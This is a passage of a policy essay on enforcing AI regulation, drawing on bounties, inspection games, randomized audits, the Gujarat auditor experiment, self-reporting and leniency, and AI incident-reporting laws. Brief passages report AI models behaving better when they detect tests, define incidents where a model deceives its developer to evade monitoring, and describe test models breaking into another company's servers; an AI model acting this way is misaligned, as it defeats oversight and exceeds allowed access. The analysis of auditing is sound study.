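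The programme has also become a job for a small group. An analysis in mid-2021 found that 20 people had filed 85% of all complaints. DEP's commissioner testified that one person had submitted 1,700 complaints in a day, potentially worth $150,000, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources* (2025). These complainants go where videos are easiest to get. DEP objected that the programme did not focus on the neighbourhoods where air pollution does most damage to health.

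City staff also have to review the videos. According to citymeetings.nyc (2025), the programme took up 94% of administrative staff time and 65% of inspector time in DEP's air and noise division, leaving less for dust and construction noise. Landes and Posner's model leaves out this form of excess enforcement because its enforcers pay the full cost of catching a violator. In New York, the city pays to review videos that cost almost nothing to film.

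The city then has to collect the money. A typical case waits at least 15 months for a hearing, according to Meyer (2026) in *Watchdog*, and companies can postpone it without giving a reason. In *Bus Companies and Other Commercial Vehicles Delay OATH Hearings for Idling Violations* (2026), the government watchdog Reinvent Albany accuses companies of doing this to avoid paying. Of 13,837 hearings scheduled over one month, 2,563 had already been postponed. One shuttle bus company had paid only two of the 84 violations that the tribunal had upheld. If each carried a $350 fine, the company had paid about $8 per violation. Amazon owed nearly $10 million in March 2026, according to Meyer (2026) in *Amazon Owes Nearly $10M Unpaid Fines for Idling in New York City*, and the city had recovered more than $9 million of the company's debts by late May.

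The bus industry has also sued to end the programme itself, and a trucking association filed its own suit in 2026 (Guthrie, *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law*, 2026). Earlier proposals would have halved the 25% reward and raised fines (Streetsblog NYC, *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators*, 2024). A pending bill would change the rewards, set deadlines, let some companies correct violations and give participants a code of conduct (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 561*, 2026). A smaller reward would reduce the number of videos without making companies pay sooner.

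### California's Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. The state lists about 900 such chemicals. Anyone can sue over a missing warning after giving the company and public prosecutors 60 days' notice. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and the person who sues keeps 25%. The company may also have to pay that person's lawyers.

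These cases are cheap to start because an enforcer can buy a product, send it to a laboratory and check the label for a warning. If the product exposes people to a listed chemical, the company has to prove that the amount is low enough not to need a warning. In 2018, private enforcers reached more than 800 settlements worth about $35 million, and roughly three-quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs.

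The law has led some manufacturers to remove chemicals from their products rather than print a warning. But businesses face no penalty for an unnecessary warning, so many post one without testing anything. Californians see warnings in car parks, hotels and restaurants, and can't easily tell which ones matter. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans are roasted, and the state exempted coffee the following year. Lawyers must now consult an expert before they send a notice about a missing warning, which discourages the weakest claims.

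An AI notice law with bounties could go wrong in the same way. If employers could be fined for failing to disclose a hiring tool but not for disclosing one they don't use, they might end every job advertisement with "we may use AI", and applicants would learn nothing from it. Requiring the notice to name the tool and what it measures would help, since an employer with no tool would have nothing to name.

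### AI violations that a stranger could prove

Idling is easy to prove because the video shows the whole violation, but few AI violations are that simple. The table gives examples from laws and cases discussed so far.

| Violation | What a stranger can collect | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An AI developer has not published a required safety document | A dated copy of its website | Proof that the law covers the developer, if this is disputed |
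| A shop does not disclose that personal data affects its prices | Screenshots without the notice | Proof that it uses personal data |
| An employer sends no notice about its hiring tool | The application pages and emails | Proof that it uses a tool the law covers |
| Hiring software marks down women's names | Results from several hundred matched applications | Proof that the software, rather than a recruiter, made the decisions |
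| A hiring rule indirectly excludes more women | Results from applications that differ in the suspect feature | Outcomes for real applicants |
| A dating app secretly shares photos, or a developer skips a safety test | Usually nothing | Almost all the evidence |

Only the first is about as easy as filming a truck. The next two would be almost as easy if companies had to say publicly whether they use such systems. A 25% share of New York City's $375 fine for a first missing notice would be about $94, slightly more than the smallest reward for an idling video.

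Bias tests need a larger bounty. If 400 matched applications cost $20 each to write and submit, the test costs $8,000. With a 50% chance of success, the tester needs a bounty of at least $16,000 to break even, which requires a fine of at least $64,000 if the tester receives 25% of it. A regulator might do better to pay for good tests directly, whatever the results. Testers would then have less reason to keep testing until a result looked suspicious, and the regulator could choose which products to examine.

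People paid only for violations they notice may also overlook some kinds of bias. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people which of their simulated cases most deserved review. Some participants accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren on meeting a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another thought it realistic.

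Screenshots are easy to fake. A regulator could pay the bounty only after repeating the test itself, but the company might have changed its software by then. It would be safer for the tester to register the test in advance and for the regulator to record it as it runs.

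## Inspections and audits that need no complaint

A tester sees only what a service shows its users. An inspector with legal powers can also demand internal records, such as a hiring tool's scores for every applicant, without waiting for anyone to complain. But inspectors can visit only a few companies, and they may miss violations at the ones they visit.

### The inspection game

Let a be the chance that an inspector visits a company in a given year, and d the chance that the visit uncovers a violation if there is one. The detection probability p is then a times d, so the deterrence condition becomes

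adF ≥ G,

where F is again the penalty and G is the gain from a year of breaking the rule.

An agency that inspects 10% of employers a year and uncovers half of the violations at those it inspects has a 5% chance of catching a given violation that year. An employer that gains $200,000 a year from an unlawful hiring tool will then comply only if the penalty is at least $4 million. The agency could halve the penalty needed by inspecting twice as many employers or by getting records good enough to reveal every violation at those it inspects. Getting better records might be cheaper than hiring more inspectors.

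Economists call this an inspection game because the agency also has a choice. If an inspection costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of uncovering any violation, and the agency values each discovery at $100,000, inspecting is worthwhile only when at least 20% of employers are breaking the law. Below that rate, the agency stops inspecting and violations rise again, so the rate settles at about 20%. A higher fine doesn't change this rate, because it depends only on the agency's own costs and benefits, but it does let the agency hold violations at that level with fewer inspections.

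An agency can avoid this problem by committing to a fixed number of inspections, even in years when they find few violations. Valuing the information that inspections produce can also help. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models inspectors who want to gather data as well as catch violators, and finds that their interest in data keeps them vigilant and lowers the violation rate.

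### Random or risk-based selection

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 employers, 200 are breaking the law. An agency can inspect 100 of the 1,000 and will find any violation at those it inspects. Its risk score flags 250 employers. Half of the flagged employers are violators, compared with 10% of the other 750.

| Employers inspected | Violators found | Chance of inspection if flagged | Chance of inspection if not flagged |
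|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random from all 1,000 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 chosen at random from the flagged group | 50 | 40% | 0% |
| 70 from the flagged group and 30 from the rest, at random within each | 38 | 28% | 4% |

Random selection finds the fewest violators, but every employer faces some risk of inspection. It also gives an estimate of how common violations are, in this case between about 13% and 27% of the 1,000 employers.

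Inspecting only flagged employers finds more than twice as many violators. However, the 75 violators outside the flagged group face no risk of inspection, and any other employer that knows its score is low can start breaking the law knowing it won't be inspected. The agency also can't estimate the overall violation rate or find out that its score is wrong. If it bases next year's score on this year's findings, it will keep inspecting the same kinds of employer.

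The mixed design gives up 12 of those 50 discoveries to avoid these problems. The agency can scale up the results from each group to estimate the total number of violators, although the estimate for unflagged employers will be rough because it rests on only 30 inspections. For AI rules, where nobody knows the rate of violations, this trade seems well worth making.

### Reports from third parties

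Denmark used random audits to find out where people cheat on their taxes. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The audits found substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority.

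The experiment randomised the audits but not the type of income, so some of the difference could have other causes. Still, an obvious explanation is that someone who leaves out part of their wages contradicts a record the tax authority already holds, so a computer can find the discrepancy without an inspector.

AI regulators could use similar records. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, know roughly how much each customer uses. Illinois's new law on advanced AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). If cloud providers had to report training runs above that size, a developer could not easily hide that the law applied to it. Vendors of hiring software could report which features each employer had switched on. A regulator could then check employers' own statements, including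 the reports on outcomes by race and sex that Kim and Eisler propose.

These reports would cover much less than a wage record does. A cloud provider's records show how much computing a developer bought, but not whether it ran the required safety tests. A developer with its own data centres has no outside provider to report on it, and one that splits its training between several providers might stay below the reporting threshold at each. An employer has little reason to understate wages, since they usually reduce its taxable profit, but a cloud provider might not want to upset one of its largest customers, and some providers build or invest in AI models themselves. A reporting duty would therefore need penalties for false reports and occasional checks of the provider's billing records.

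### What happens on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many air quality stations measure particle pollution only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year in advance. Daily measurement costs about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for the one-in-six schedule. The less frequent schedule saves about $12 million a year across roughly 600 stations.

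Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Around stations that measured only one day in six, particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around stations that measured every day, and it disappeared when a one-in-six station closed. It's hard to think of anything except the monitoring schedule that would explain this pattern.

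Counties face costly restrictions if they exceed the limit, and local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On days when the monitors were running, they were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. The EPA chose a fixed cycle because a random one would have been harder to administer, but the predictable schedule made it possible to prepare for each measurement.

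AI audits announced in advance have the same problem. An employer could switch off a questionable feature for the week of an inspection, which is much easier than shutting down a factory. An inspector can prevent this by arriving unannounced, or by asking for records from the whole year and choosing at random which weeks to examine.

Surprise visits are less useful when the system being tested can detect the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, which Zou mentions, detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. Some AI models can also recognise signs that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result, even if the developer never intended this. An auditor who arrives without warning may still get misleading answers if the questions are obviously artificial.

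Auditors can make their tests more realistic by building them from real users' requests, with personal details removed. They can also compare the results with records of how the model behaved in ordinary use. Those records would serve the same purpose as Zou's satellite, which measured pollution whether or not the monitor was on. Zou's 1.6% figure can't be used to estimate how much a model's behaviour would differ between audits and ordinary use, since a model can easily change its behaviour from one request to the next.

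### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Many regulators leave routine checks to private auditors hired by the companies they audit. This creates a conflict of interest, because a strict auditor may lose customers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution.

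Some auditors under the existing system were evidently skipping measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. This happened even though auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

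The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

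At plants under the old system, auditors falsely reported a reading below the legal limit in 29% of audits, often just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly. More accurate audits changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half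 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, but they have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The effects might fade if auditors and the people checking them learned to collude.

The lesson about incentives should also apply to AI auditors, who depend on their clients for work. The experiment would be easiest to copy for hiring tools, because a second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio, like a pollution reading, from the same data. New York State's auditors did something close to this when they reviewed the same 32 companies the city had checked and found far more potential violations than the city had.

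This audit system would be harder to copy for advanced AI. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a developer's safety precautions were adequate, so a difference between their reports doesn't prove that either was careless. There are also few large developers and probably few qualified auditors. An auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems, so a new random assignment every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

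### Paying for catches or for vigilance

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) argues against the government paying auditors for each violation they find. It uses a mathematical model of a "regulatory market", in which AI companies must hire one of several government-licensed private regulators.

In the model's main example, careful work costs a private regulator 1 unit more than careless work. A careful regulator detects 60% of unsafe companies and a careless one detects none. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how safe to be. The government offers regulators 1.2 units.

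If the government pays regulators only for catching violations, a careful regulator deters companies from taking risks and then has no violations to catch. It loses 1 unit, while a careless regulator breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing in good tests, and companies go back to taking risks. Careful regulators do better than careless ones if the government instead pays every regulator unless it misses a violation. A careful regulator then makes 0.2 units, while a careless one makes nothing because it loses its payment when the unsafe companies it missed come to light.

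The result depends on careful regulators being able to deter companies. If companies take the risk anyway, even a careful regulator misses many violations and often loses its pay. Very generous payments can solve this, but they can also lead regulators to slow down companies whose work isn't dangerous.

A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes the government always discovers what the private regulators missed. If the government discovered only a fraction m of the misses, a careless regulator would keep its payment the rest of the time. With a payment of g, careful work would be worth its extra cost of 1 only when gm is greater than 1. Re-examining a random 20% of companies, as in Gujarat, would therefore require a payment of more than 5 units instead of just over 1.

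This is theory, and the Gujarat experiment did not compare the two kinds of payment. But its bonus rewarded accuracy, which avoids the main problem with paying auditors for the violations they find. An auditor earned as much for correctly reporting that a plant was clean as for correctly reporting that it was dirty.

### Companies that redesign after being caught

All of this assumes that a company stops breaking the rule once caught. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) study what happens when the company can instead pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because the law limits the penalty, the company in their model may comply from the start, break the rule until the regulator recognises the violation, or keep redesigning the violation indefinitely.

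In a simplified example, a company gains $100,000 a month from a violation, the maximum fine is $200,000, and a redesign costs $300,000. The redesign and the next fine together cost $500,000, so redesigning is profitable if the new version lasts more than five months.

| Time the regulator takes to catch each version | Company's best choice | Cases for the regulator | Duration of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
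| 12 months | Keep redesigning | 1 a year | Indefinite |
| 6 months | Keep redesigning | 2 a year | Indefinite |
| 4 months | Break the rule once, then stop | 1 in total | 4 months |
| 1 month | Comply | None | None |

A regulator that buys AI monitoring software and cuts the time it takes from 12 months to six has doubled its workload without preventing any harm, which Jin and colleagues call congestion. The investment pays off only if the regulator becomes faster than a threshold, in this case five months. If the company uses AI to cut the cost of a redesign to $100,000, the threshold falls to three months, and a regulator that takes four months is no longer fast enough.

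The legal article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* makes the same argument about competition law and extends it to phishing, robocalls and investment scams. Similarly, if a regulator bans hiring software from using employment gaps, a vendor might replace them with another feature that excludes nearly as many women. One remedy is to regulate the software's results. A limit on the impact ratio would apply to every version of the tool, and an inspector could use the same test each time. Larger fines would also help by making each new version less profitable.

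Monitoring software also raises false alarms, which someone has to check. If 200 of 10,000 employers are violators, software that flags 90% of violators and 5% of innocent employers produces 180 correct flags and 490 false ones. An agency with time to review 100 flags will find about 27 violators. If the software flagged every violator, that figure would rise only to about 29. If it still flagged 90% of violators but only 1% of innocent employers, reviewers would find about 65. Jin and colleagues point out that when reviewers are scarce, avoiding false alarms can matter as much as detecting more violations.

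### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no such requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will start in 2028 and apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each year an auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

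The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer from making payment depend on the results. These rules prevent direct bribes, but an auditor who wants next year's contract is still under pressure to please the developer. The text does not provide for auditors to be assigned at random or paid centrally, or for their work to be checked again.

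Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. By that definition, the "independent third party" in Illinois is an external auditor. In the other laws they survey, this arrangement is common, and companies often check themselves.

| Law | Who does the audit or assessment | When |
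|---|---|---|
| Illinois's AI safety law | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An auditor the employer hires | Before first use, then every year |
| EU Digital Services Act | An auditor the platform hires, for at most ten years in a row | Every year |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The company itself or an approved outside body | Before sale and after major changes |
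| GDPR, high-risk data processing | Usually the company itself | Before processing and when the risk changes |

In the inspection game, an annual audit of every large developer makes the audit probability *a* equal to 1, so deterrence depends on how much the auditor finds and the consequences for the developer. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the maximum penalties are the same as New York's. With fines that low, the main deterrent may be bad publicity. The Senate text makes this possible by requiring the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

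Illinois could adopt the Gujarat reforms without replacing its law entirely. Large developers could pay a fee into a state fund, and the state could use the money to assign each one an auditor from an approved list for three years at a time. A second team could recheck a random sample of the auditors' findings. The Senate text already requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, so the state may have a way to collect the money.

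### How much access auditors need

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access to a system. This lets them send it any input and see the output, but not how it works inside. It is enough to test whether a hiring tool scores two similar CVs differently. The same test works on systems with different designs, and auditors can run it before a system goes on sale. But as Cen and Alur acknowledge, auditors can't learn from black-box access what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. To find out whether a developer skipped a safety test, an auditor has to see internal documents and talk to staff.

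The Illinois audits will mostly concern questions of this second kind. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. What counts as "reasonably necessary" is open to dispute, and a developer that picks its own auditor can choose one that is unlikely to press for more.

Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, which shows how the burden of proof affects how much access an auditor needs. Suppose an auditor can submit only 100 men's and 100 women's applications to a hiring tool, and it advances 40 of the men and 30 of the women. If the tool treated both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so an auditor who presumes the tool is fair would probably let it pass. With 400 applications from each group and the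 same rates, chance would produce such a gap only about 0.3% of the time, and the tool would fail.

A company whose tool is presumed fair therefore has a reason to limit the auditor's access. If the company instead had to prove that its tool met a standard, too little data would count against it, and it would want the auditor to run more tests. But a small employer with a fair tool and few applicants might never collect enough data to pass.

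### Trade secrets, cost and box-ticking

Companies object that auditors could leak valuable information. Black-box tests largely avoid this, because the auditor never sees the code or the training data. For internal documents, the Illinois Senate text lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and limit their note-taking, copying and removal of materials. These limits reasonably protect model designs or details of dangerous abilities. But if the first auditor can't keep notes, a second will struggle to check the work. A better rule would let auditors keep full working papers in a secure room at the developer's offices, where the state's own reviewers could read them. Those reviewers need fuller access than the Senate text guarantees, since it allows redactions even in the copy of the report that officials request.

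Cost is a weaker objection to auditing the largest developers. A $2 million audit would equal 0.4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and a smaller share for a bigger one. Cost matters more for the many ordinary employers that use AI, which is a reason to inspect a random sample of them instead of requiring each to buy an audit every year.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future AI systems will be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision, which would weaken the trade-off between safety and innovation. They admit in Lawfare that the timing is uncertain, and that burdensome rules introduced too early could delay the systems that would make compliance cheap. But a company with such systems could also generate a convincing safety report in minutes without running the tests, so auditors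 would need to check more of the underlying records.

The most convincing objection to audits is that they can become box-ticking. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which largely requires it to write a safety framework and follow it. A developer with a vague framework could pass easily, while one that made ambitious promises and broke a few would get a worse report. Annual audits could therefore encourage developers to promise less. Skadden notes that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, but standards for AI are still being developed.

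Gujarat's regulator had stopped reading its audit reports carefully because it didn't trust them, which gave auditors even less reason to measure anything. Random repeat checks can break that cycle by giving officials a reason to believe the reports, but the checks can't strengthen a weak framework. For that, the law would have to set minimum tests that every large developer must run, and auditors would have to repeat some of them on the model that customers use.

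## Requiring companies to report their own violations and incidents

A company usually knows more about its own AI systems than an auditor can learn in a few weeks. If it reported its own violations, nobody else would have to find them. But a company that expects a violation to go unpunished will report it only if doing so does it little harm.

### When it pays to confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement. A violator that stays silent pays the fine F with probability p, so silence costs it pF on average. If the penalty after a report is Fᵣ, a risk-neutral company reports itself when

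Fᵣ ≤ pF.

If a violation has a 2% chance of being discovered and the fine is $10 million, companies will report it only if the penalty for a reported violation is $200,000 or less. Offering to halve the fine will produce no reports, because a certain $5 million fine is much worse than a 2% chance of a $10 million one.

A large discount for self-reporting hardly weakens deterrence if the reduced fine is just below what violators would expect to pay by staying silent. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so a violator who doesn't report expects to pay $100. If the fine after a report is $99, violators will report themselves and still pay almost as much on average as before.

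When a company reports its own violation, the regulator saves the cost of finding and proving it, and the company pays a small, certain fine instead of running a small risk of a ruinous one. Reporting also makes it possible to limit the damage sooner. Polinsky and Shavell mention toxic leaks, which are easier to contain if the factory reports them early. Similarly, if a hiring-software vendor reports a fault, employers can reconsider the applicants the software wrongly rejected.

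Self-reporting can't make up for a fine that is too low. A company that gains $2 million from a violation could report it, pay a $200,000 fine and keep $1.8 million. The discount for self-reporting also has to grow as outside detection gets weaker.

| Chance of detection without a report | Highest penalty that attracts a report if the fine is $10 million | If the fine is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
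| 20% | $2 million | $200,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 2% | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.5% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 0% | None | None |

A regulator that replaced inspections with self-reporting would probably receive fewer self-reports. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) examined a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme that reduces penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. It found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement.

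These figures also leave out the other costs of reporting. A company that reports a violation may lose customers, face lawsuits and have to give up a profitable practice. If those costs come to $300,000, a company with a 2% chance of a $10 million fine won't report even if the regulator waives the fine. Keeping reports confidential reduces these costs, but the victims still don't find out.

### Leniency for the first cartel member to confess

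Competition authorities compensate for a low chance of detecting cartels by making each member fear that another will confess first. Every member of a price-fixing cartel has evidence against the rest. In 1993 the US Justice Department revised a leniency programme that had achieved little, and began to give automatic immunity to only the first member to confess. More than 50 other authorities have adopted similar programmes.

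Suppose each member faces a $10 million fine and investigators have a 2% chance of finding the cartel. Silence costs each member $200,000 on average. If a member thinks there is also a 10% chance that another will confess first, the average rises to almost $1.2 million, while being the first to confess costs nothing. Since all the members can do this calculation, each has reason to worry that another will confess first.

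Hidden cartels can't be counted, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used a model to predict how the number of cartels discovered would change if leniency for members who confess worked. Discoveries should jump at first, as members of existing cartels confess, and then fall as fewer new cartels form. US cases over a 20-year period followed this pattern, which is consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence.

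Other results are less encouraging. Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found that the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on when cartels broke up, although there was some sign that fewer formed. Brenner (2009) found no increase in the number of cartels detected after the European Union introduced its first leniency programme.

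Many confessions also come only after an investigation has begun. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimate that this was true of 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the Justice Department. Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts this pattern, since an investigation raises p, the probability of being caught. Leniency may therefore help authorities more in proving cases than in finding them. The OECD (2023) lists a credible threat of detection by other means among the conditions for a successful leniency programme.

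If a hiring-software vendor and its customers are both liable for a biased tool, a regulator could offer immunity to whichever reports first, giving each a reason to report before the other does. A developer that skips a safety test on its own has no accomplice who might report it, but its employees might go to the regulator. That possibility puts pressure on the company to report first, much as cartel members put pressure on one another.

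### Aviation's trade of penalties for information

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood their clearance to descend and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, air traffic controllers and others report such warnings to NASA, which can't punish anyone. NASA removes the names and passes on the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, even if the Federal Aviation Administration learns about the violation some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

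Aviation's incident reporting system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Because pilots aren't penalized after they report, even a small chance of getting caught is reason enough to file. This weakens deterrence, since a careless pilot can avoid a fine by filing a report. Weaker deterrence is tolerable in aviation because pilots are on the plane, which gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than a fine does.

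An employer, by contrast, may not suffer when its software wrongly rejects applicants, and may even save money. Immunity would then remove one of its few reasons to obey the law. Non-punitive reporting is better suited to accidents that nobody wanted, such as an AI agent deleting its users' files, especially if other developers could make the same mistake.

### Incident-reporting duties in AI laws

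The main reporting duties in AI laws cover incidents, which may or may not involve a violation. A developer that reports a serious accident is therefore not admitting that it broke a rule, but the report may prompt officials to check whether the developer followed its own safety framework.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has given developers of advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four situations:

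- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

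Biased hiring tools and secret transfers of data fall outside this definition. In the most prominent AI accident of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. That apparently fell outside the definition too. A state official said at a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the break-in would trigger the reporting duties in California, New York or Illinois. The main obstacle is probably that no one was physically injured. OpenAI, which disclosed the break-in itself, later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

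New York's reporting duty begins on January 1, 2027. The state uses the same term, with a definition largely modelled on California's, but gives companies only 72 hours to report. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU AI Act requires reports of a broader range of incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report any "serious incident" to the national authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore count. The provider normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

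The act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 73. But the article covers only high-risk systems, so under the European Commission's proposed postponement it would have no practical effect on hiring tools until as late as December 2027. Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

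| Duty | Who receives the report | What becomes public | Maximum penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, 72 hours from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
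| EU, high-risk systems, usually 15 days | National authority | No general duty to publish reports | Set by each country |
| EU, most advanced general-purpose models, without undue delay | AI Office | No general duty to publish reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The cost of silence varies enormously. With a 2% chance that anyone discovers a missing report, the expected fine is $20,000 in California, but up to €6 million in Europe for a developer of one of the most advanced models with €10 billion in revenue. The chance of discovery would be much higher after an accident that injured people, but a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory might be known only to a few employees. (The state laws protect some of those employees if they report it.)

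California's reports are mostly secret. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and the versions sent to the governor and legislators may have parts removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The statutory text in Counsel Stack allows officials to share reports with the federal government and state agencies, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries are also exempt from records requests.

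The state doesn't appear to have said how many incident reports it had received by late 2026, and its first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that incidents are rare, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that developers are missing incidents or hiding them.

The secrecy makes some sense if the main purpose is to inform officials. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and argues that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. But unlike NASA, California doesn't promise developers protection from penalties in return for a report. The point of the aviation system was to pass on warnings, but California's law doesn't require the state to warn other developers.

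### Why a company might prefer not to know

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that monitors its models poorly may discover it late or never. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the 2026 break-in days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests.

A company may even choose not to monitor its employees if discovering and reporting a violation would make it liable. Jennifer Arlen made this argument in 1994, as Polinsky and Shavell note, and developed it with Reinier Kraakman in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). Monitoring discourages employees from breaking the law, which reduces the company's expected fines. But it also produces evidence of the violations that still occur, which increases the expected fines. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by not monitoring.

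Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employer's hiring tool has been breaking discrimination law. The fine is $10 million, and p is 2% if the employer never checks. An audit costs $50,000 and would reveal any bias, but the audit report would raise p to 20%, because a whistleblower, an inspector or a rejected applicant's lawyer could obtain it. The table shows what the employer expects to pay for any violation so far.

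| Employer's choice | Expected cost, including the audit |
|---|---|
| Never check | $60,000 |
| Audit and stay silent | $650,000 |
| Audit and report any violation, with a penalty of $200,000 | $110,000 |
| Audit and report any violation, with a penalty of $33,000 | About $60,000 |

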